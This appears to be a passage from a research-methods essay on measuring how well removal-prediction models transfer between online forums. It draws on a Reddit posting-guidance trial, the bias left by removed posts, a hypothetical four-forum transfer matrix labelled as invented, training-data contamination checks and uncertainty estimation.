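*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of this kind on Reddit. Post Guidance checks a draft against rules that moderators set up and can show the author a message or block the post. For example, r/AskReddit requires every title to end with a question mark, and the tool can enforce this before the author submits the post. The trial included 97,616 people who opened the posting form in one of 33 subreddits in the summer of 2023. Half of them got the tool, and the researchers followed each person for 28 days.

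| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |
| Share of submitted posts removed | 56.5% | 47.3% |

People with guidance submitted fewer posts, but more of their posts stayed up. They also received 36% more upvotes. That figure may overstate the effect of giving everyone the tool, because posts from the two groups competed for votes in the same feeds.

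This design would allow an unusually clean transfer test. Researchers could train one model to predict removals using posts written without guidance and another using the same number of posts written with it, then test both on new posts written with guidance. The same moderators judged both groups during the same weeks, so different standards are unlikely to explain any gap in accuracy between the models. Most of the gap would come from changes in what people submitted, so the test would be close to one of pure covariate shift.

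A model might rely on the features that the tool removes. In a forum with the question mark rule, a title without a question mark is a strong sign that a post will be removed. Once the tool blocks such titles, a model that relied on this cue has to predict removals from other features. A model trained on posts written without guidance would also tend to predict too many removals among posts written with it, since the removal rate with guidance was 9 points lower.

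The groups aren't perfectly matched, because the guidance may change who submits a post as well as how they write it. If the guidance discourages newcomers, and moderators treat newcomers more strictly, similar texts could have different removal rates in the two groups. The researchers could check this by comparing the account ages of posters in each group.

The trial varied a tool that individual people saw, so it can't show what happens when a whole community has a different rule. A smaller experiment in 2024 came closer to testing this by randomly assigning 520 people to six Reddit forums for political discussion. Two forums had incentives, two had moderation and two had neither. The participants discussed 20 issues, including gun control and student debt, and 331 of them wrote a total of 5,819 comments. Among those who commented, neither incentives nor moderation clearly changed how many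 comments they wrote.

The experiment also gives some idea of how much people keep their commenting habits in a new setting. For 286 participants, the researchers could compare comments in the experiment with the same person's comments elsewhere on Reddit. The correlation was 0.53 for average length and 0.22 for toxicity. Two platforms with the same rules but different users would therefore probably contain different kinds of text.

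With two forums per condition, researchers could check whether a transfer gap is larger than the ordinary difference between forums. They could train a model on one moderated forum and test it on the other moderated forum, then on the two forums with neither intervention. If it did equally badly on all three, moderation would be unlikely to explain the poor results. But with so few forums, one heated argument or one prolific user could skew the comparison. Each forum also had only about 970 comments, so a model would have to learn most of what it needs from other data.

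None of the studies described here was designed to test a language model this way. They measured what people posted, how others responded or what happened in the market. Their data could support such tests if the researchers kept the texts and can share them.

### What removals hide

All these designs can give wrong results if researchers see only the posts that moderators left up. In the Post Guidance trial, guidance reduced submissions by 13%, but 24,527 posts from people with guidance stayed up, compared with 23,268 from people without it. Someone who later downloaded only the surviving posts could easily conclude that guidance encouraged people to post. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could measure the drop because two of them worked at Reddit and the team had its internal records.

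When the removed posts are missing, researchers can at least calculate how much they might matter. Suppose that moderators removed a share *m* of a forum's comments, and that a share *v* of the surviving comments are hateful. The share among all the original comments must lie between two limits:

lowest: (1 − *m*) × *v*

highest: (1 − *m*) × *v* + *m*

The lower limit assumes that none of the removed comments were hateful, and the upper limit assumes that all of them were. If moderators removed 20% of the comments and 5% of the rest are hateful, between 4% and 24% of the original comments were hateful.

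Singh and colleagues made a similar upper estimate for Reddit by counting every sentence in a removed comment as hateful. The table shows the percentage of hateful sentences in four of the communities they studied.

| Community | Reddit, surviving comments | Reddit, upper estimate | Discord |
|---|---|---|---|
| nosleep | 4.2 | 26.6 | 11.3 |
| sports | 7.1 | 27.3 | 10.7 |
| history | 0.6 | 14.6 | 6.4 |
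| Overwatch | 1.2 | 2.2 | 25.8 |

In ten of the 15 communities, Discord had a higher share of hateful sentences than Reddit's upper estimate, so removals alone probably don't explain the difference in those communities. In the other five, including the first three in the table, Reddit's upper estimate was higher. Moderators had removed a quarter of nosleep's Reddit comments. Many of those comments may have broken rules unrelated to hate, so the true Reddit figure is probably well below the upper estimate of 26.6%, but the surviving comments don't show whether it is above or below Discord's 11.3%. The Discord figures could also be too low if deleted messages left no record.

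Missing posts can also bias a model. In the group without guidance, moderators and automatic filters removed 30,232 posts. A model trained to predict votes on the surviving posts wouldn't learn what was wrong with the removed ones. If those included most of the advertisements, for instance, the model might give a well-written advertisement a high score. This wouldn't matter much on the same forum, where moderators would keep removing such posts, but it could cause many errors on a forum that leaves them up.

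Some posts are missing because people never wrote them. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) used 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025 to examine how people behaved after a removal. Large drops in posting were most common after a removal notice from a moderation team's shared account and least common after one from a bot. Bots may handle more of the minor violations, so who sent the notice may not be the cause. But if removals drive some people away, even a record of every submitted post would leave out what those people would have written.

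## How to design a test that tells the explanations apart

Most of these studies rule out one or two explanations for a transfer gap and leave the others open. A new study could rule out more by planning all its comparisons before training any models. Consider a study of four hypothetical personal-finance forums called Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm. Ash requires real names and pays for popular posts. Birch and Elm allow pseudonyms and award points for upvotes. Cedar is anonymous, has no voting and removes very little. All four have agreed to share their comments, including those that moderators removed.

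### Choosing the claim and the labels

The researchers first write down the claim they want to test, which here is that a model trained to predict removals on one forum can predict them on a second forum almost as well as a model trained on the second. They also define "almost as well" before seeing the results, say as an AUROC at most 0.03 lower, because they might be tempted to choose a generous margin afterward.

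Testing this claim requires labels from the platforms themselves. Testing a claim about recognising harmful financial advice would instead require expert annotators, since moderators also delete harmless comments that are off topic. Even for the original claim, the researchers should leave out removals that had nothing to do with the comment itself, such as those made when moderators closed a whole thread.

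### The transfer matrix

Next, they train one model on each forum and test every model on all four. Each model starts from the same language model and learns from 8,000 comments, half of them removed. Each forum's test set has 2,000 other comments, also half removed. The results form a *transfer matrix*, shown here with invented AUROC scores.

| Trained on | Tested on Ash | Tested on Birch | Tested on Cedar | Tested on Elm |
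|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Birch | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Cedar | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Elm | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

The baseline for each column is the model trained on that column's forum. On Cedar, for example, the Ash model scores 0.62 and the Cedar model 0.72, so the transfer gap from Ash to Cedar is 0.10. The average of all 12 gaps is also about 0.10.

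If comments by one user, or from one thread, appear in both the training and test sets, the Birch model can do well on Birch by recognising a person or an argument, which would inflate the baseline. The researchers should therefore keep each user and each thread on one side of the split as far as possible. People who post on both Birch and Elm make transfer between those forums look easier, as do copied texts. For example, the larger WildChat release contains the smaller one, so Suh and Chang removed duplicates across their datasets before comparing them.

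The researchers should also train models on three forums and test them on the fourth, leaving out each forum in turn. Each model should train on 8,000 comments in total, so that any advantage over the single-forum models comes from the variety of forums and not from the amount of data. The researchers must not use the fourth forum to choose the model's settings or prompts.

### Matching the samples

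Ash might remove 30% of its comments and Cedar only 5%. Without balanced training sets, the Ash model would learn to flag far more comments than the Cedar model. *DefVerify (2024)* suggests this balance matters more than the amount of data. Shrinking a hate-speech training set had little effect on how well the model did on other datasets, but its scores clearly fell when only 10% of the training texts were hateful.

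Balanced training makes the predicted probabilities too high for real use, but the researchers can correct them by multiplying the predicted odds of removal by the forum's real odds. On Cedar, the real odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. A prediction of 80% has odds of 4, which the correction reduces to 0.21, or a probability of about 17%.

The samples should also come from the same months and have similar topics and lengths. A shared topic isn't enough. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media (2023)*, a model trained on one dataset about sexism scored 87% on that dataset and 52% on another dataset about sexism.

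Conversations matched on topic and length still differ in many ways between platforms. A classifier that predicts which platform a conversation came from can help reduce these differences. When Suh and Chang chose conversations with similar classifier scores, the datasets became more alike in topic and purpose. For LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, the difference in what users were trying to do fell from 13.1 points to 1.6, on a scale where 100 means no overlap. Two random halves of one dataset differ by about 1.3 points.

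Matching can also remove part of what the researchers want to study. If Ash's rules lead people to write longer comments, matching on length hides that effect. The researchers should report the gap both before and after matching.

### When outside data beats the baseline

Sometimes the transfer gap is negative, meaning the model trained elsewhere did better. Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, found this with three collections of practice counselling conversations from one university, 195 conversations in total. In two collections, medical students advised a patient about a tick bite or a parent about vaccination. In the third, trainee teachers talked to parents. Experts rated each conversation from 1 to 5.

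Small language models scored the transcripts for qualities such as empathy and structure. A statistical model combined these scores with measurements such as voice, gaze and smiling to predict the expert's rating. Its predictions had an average rank correlation with the experts' ratings of 0.533 when it was trained on the other two collections, compared with 0.420 when it was trained on the same collection it was tested on. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

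Unequal training size explains about a quarter of this difference. The model trained on 110 to 142 conversations when they came from the other collections, but only 42 to 68 when they came from the same one. When Hallmen and André cut the outside training sets to the smaller size, the correlation fell to 0.506, which removed 0.027 of the 0.113 difference.

The method for scoring the baseline may explain more. The collections were too small for separate test sets, so Hallmen and André used *cross-validation*. They split each collection into five parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the other four. They then ranked all the predictions together, although they came from five different models.

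*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows why this can lower a score. If one part contains highly rated conversations, the other four have a lower average, so the model trained on them tends to guess too low for that part. In simulations with random data, a fair test would give an average AUROC of 0.5, but a common method scored 0.23 when each test part was a single example. The effect weakens as the parts get larger, so it was probably much milder in the counselling study.

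Hallmen and André also compared the models within each part, where all the baseline's predictions come from one model. The table shows the outside-trained model's lead in each comparison.

| Comparison | Full system | Transcript scores only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.113 | 0.057 |
| Equal training size | 0.086 | 0.042 |
| Within the same test parts | 0.065 | 0.006 |

They never applied both corrections at once. If the two effects add up, the full system's advantage would be about 0.04, and the advantage with transcript scores alone would be slightly below zero. These estimates are rough because the effects may overlap and a correlation within a part of only 10 to 17 conversations is very noisy.

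The baseline also benefited because some actors played a role in several conversations. When Hallmen and André kept each actor's conversations together, the full system's vaccination baseline fell from 0.380 to 0.205. They had also compared prompts using expert ratings of 30 conversations, ten from each collection, so no collection was completely new to the system. That may have raised both scores, but it probably doesn't explain the difference between them. The study is good evidence that outside data can do about as well as a small amount of local data, and weaker evidence that it does better.

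*When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) reports a similar result in a transfer matrix of 14 languages. Models trained on Arabic or Indonesian posts detected hate speech in Persian better than the model trained on Persian posts did. But the Arabic and Indonesian models were each trained on about 9,000 posts, and the Persian model on 2,060. Bokaei and colleagues equalised the training sets where they could, but several languages, including Persian, had too few hateful posts. Training the Arabic model on only 2,060 posts would show how much of its advantage came from having more training data.

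In the four-forum study, the researchers can check each baseline by training it on 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 comments. If the Cedar model is still improving quickly at 8,000, its score of 0.72 understates what a model could learn from Cedar, so a small gap between it and a transferred model would be less impressive.

### Forums that a model has already read

Every model in the matrix starts from a language model that was already trained on much of the public web, probably including parts of Birch and Elm. An Ash model might therefore do well on Birch because of what the language model had already learned about Birch rather than anything it learned from Ash. Kim and colleagues found that ChatGPT predicted Reddit removals better when told the subreddit's name, which suggests that models do pick up such knowledge.

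Developers' documentation rarely shows what data a model was trained on. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases. None met the paper's standard for disclosing overlap between training data and tests, and only three met its standard for disclosing the mix of subject areas in the training data.

Training on text from a platform could raise a model's score even if the test comments are new. *Gaperon (2025)* reports that models with high scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text, tended to do much better on items from the advice site WikiHow than on the other items. It was unclear whether training on WikiHow had helped these models or they were simply more capable.

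Prior training on the exact texts may matter only a little in some tasks. In *SynBench (2025)*, the open model OLMo 2 generated artificial substitutes for 4,000 sentences, and classifiers learned from the substitutes. The classifiers recovered only 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more of the improvement that the real sentences gave when OLMo 2 had been trained on all the originals than when it had been trained on none.

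#### Finding texts that are new to the model

The simplest remedy is to test on comments written after the language model's training data ended. But Tan, Li and Shen (2026), whose benchmark *Uncheatable Eval* is made of newly published texts, caution that recent publication doesn't guarantee that the model hasn't seen a text. For instance, a new comment may repeat an old one. A developer's stated cutoff can also be misleading. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched OLMo 2's training data for US Federal Reserve documents and found none from the last year before the stated cutoff.

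Researchers can also test models on data from private communities. Hallmen and André's recordings were never released, so the language models that scored them had probably not been trained on the transcripts. Researchers should still check the training data where they can. *Critical Confabulation (2025)* searched OLMo 2's training data for its own collection of unpublished texts and classed at least 500 documents as already seen.

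Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not reliably solve the problem. According to *Simulated Ignorance Fails (2026)*, a model's forecasts may still benefit from its knowledge of later events even when its reasoning doesn't mention them.

#### How well checks for memorised text work

Researchers who can't search a model's training data sometimes use *membership inference*, which uses the model's predictions to estimate whether a text was in that data. Many of these methods classify a text as training data if the model predicts its words unusually well. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on texts that were or were not in OLMo 2's training data, matching the two groups on wording and, where possible, date and quality. The best methods had an average AUROC of 0.68. On posts from two Stack Exchange boards, the average across methods was only about 0.60.

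In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) got even weaker results with older and smaller models. They stopped partway through a model's training and compared texts it had already trained on with texts that came later in the same shuffled data. Six methods had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing.

These checks can look much more accurate when the two groups of texts differ in date. In an earlier experiment that *CheckMIABench* describes, a program that only counted words identified 94.7% of older Wikipedia articles while wrongly flagging 5% of newer ones. It had no access to a language model, so it was detecting the articles' age, not whether a model had been trained on them. In Shi and colleagues' tests, dropping the matching changed one method's AUROC by as much as 0.42.

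Text can also be easy to predict without being familiar. In *Uncheatable Eval*, one of Google's Gemma models could compress new C++ code to 3.2% of its original size, but new English fiction only to 9.2%, because code is more repetitive. Posts on a forum where people follow a template could look memorised for the same reason.

Searching the training data directly is far more informative, but it requires an open model such as OLMo 2. Shi and colleagues split each text into overlapping runs of 13 tokens and counted it as unseen only if fewer than 20% of the runs appeared in the training data. In the four-forum study, the researchers could build the matrix twice, once with a strong current model and once with an open one. For the open model, they could then compare the gap on comments found in the training data with the gap on comments not found there.

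Researchers could also test whether the model has memorized outcomes. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above or below 2%. Models whose training data ended too early to include the answer still reached an AUROC of up to 0.64, apparently by relying on general patterns in dates and periods. A model's score should therefore be compared with theirs rather than with the 0.5 expected from chance. Six of seven modern models beat a set of models whose training data couldn't have included the answers. For the forums, researchers could give a model only the forum's name, the date and the thread's title, and ask whether moderators removed a given reply. If it does much better than a model trained before the thread existed, it may have memorized the thread.

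### What each explanation predicts

Once the matrix is ready, the researchers can run four more tests. First, they remove suspected surface marks, such as signatures or flairs, and rerun the same trained models. Second, they add the target forum's rules to the prompt. Third, they ask moderators from two forums to judge the same comments without seeing where each came from. Fourth, they repeat the comparison with matched samples.

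| Explanation | Marks removed | Rules supplied | Same comments judged by both forums | Samples matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned something general | Scores barely change | Scores barely change | Moderators mostly agree | Gap stays small |
| The forums have different standards | Gap remains | Gap shrinks if the rules describe what moderators really do | Moderators disagree more across forums than within one | Gap remains |
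| The model relies on surface marks | Score on its own forum falls, and the gap usually shrinks | Gap remains | Moderators mostly agree | Gap remains unless matching also removes the marks |
| The comparison was uneven | Gap remains | Gap remains | Moderators mostly agree | Gap shrinks |

The rules test works only if the model has learned to use rules. A model trained only on Ash sees the same rules with every comment, so it can ignore them. The researchers should instead use the models trained on three forums, pairing each training comment with its own forum's rules, and then supply the fourth forum's rules at test time. They should also test with the wrong forum's rules, because any extra text in the prompt might change the scores.

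Removing marks can also shrink the gap by making the Birch model worse on Birch, so the researchers need to check that the Ash model's score there rises.

The researchers could ask two separate panels from each forum to judge the same 300 comments, to distinguish disagreement between forums from ordinary inconsistency. They can then use Cai and colleagues' decomposition to estimate how much of the rise in error comes from changed labels, although noisy removals could inflate that estimate.

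### Uncertainty with four forums

Four forums give 12 ordered pairs, because each of the four models can transfer to three other forums. But the 12 gaps aren't independent. Cedar alone affects six of them, so if Cedar is unusual, half the results are too.

Error bars calculated from individual comments don't account for differences between forums. With 2,000 test comments per forum, the error bars on the average gap might run from 0.09 to 0.11, but that range only shows how much the average would vary with new comments from the same four forums.

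For a rough estimate of that, the researchers can leave out one forum at a time. The average gap is 0.082 without Ash, 0.118 without Birch, 0.082 without Cedar and 0.112 without Elm. A standard method called the jackknife turns the spread of these four averages into a standard error:

√(¾ × sum of squared differences from their mean) = 0.029

With only four forums, a 95% interval extends about 3.18 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 0.01 to 0.19. This interval is approximate and assumes the forums are a fair sample of the ones the researchers care about. Adding forums would narrow it, but collecting ten times as many comments from the same four forums would barely change it.

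It is also risky to explain patterns in such a small matrix. Birch and Elm both award points for upvotes, and they have the smallest average gap of any pair. This is weak evidence that their reward system explains the small gap, because there are only six possible pairs and this one would come first by chance one time in six. Arunkumar and colleagues faced a similar limit in one of their tests, where they had 25 years of data and the smallest possible *p*-value was therefore 1/25, or 0.04.

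Published error bars often leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of datasets. Bokaei and colleagues trained each model five times with different random seeds, and the scores varied by less than one point. This shows that training was stable, but another Persian dataset might have given a very different result. Hallmen and André point out that the 95% interval for their gap, from 0.067 to 0.157, applies only to their three collections.

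### Which claims the results would support

The researchers should decide in advance which claim each pattern of results would support.

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Scores are well above chance, and the gap stays within 0.03 on every forum, including on comments new to the language model | The model learned a standard for removals that these forums share |
| The gap is small only on comments the language model may have read | The model may know the target forum already, so the test doesn't show transfer |
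| The gap closes when the samples match | The original comparison was uneven |
| The gap closes because transfer improves when marks are removed, and moderators agree on the same comments | The model relied on surface marks |
| The gap remains, and moderators disagree more across forums than within them | The forums apply different standards |
| The gap remains, but moderators agree and no tested mark matters | The cause is still unknown and may be an untested mark or information missing from the text |
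| The model trained elsewhere beats the baseline | Outside data is useful here, but the baseline may be too weak |

Real results will probably be mixed. Suppose the average gap falls from 0.10 to 0.07 when the samples match, and to 0.05 when the researchers also remove signatures and flairs, with the second fall mostly due to better transfer. Suppose also that panels from the same forum agree on 88% of comments, and panels from different forums agree on 80%. The researchers could say that uneven samples and surface marks explain about half of the average gap on these four forums, and that the moderators' standards also differ. To show that Ash's real-name rule or its payments caused the difference in standards, they would need a change in one of those rules, ideally with random assignment. And with an interval as wide as 0.01 to 0.19, they couldn't say how large the gap would be on a fifth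 forum.
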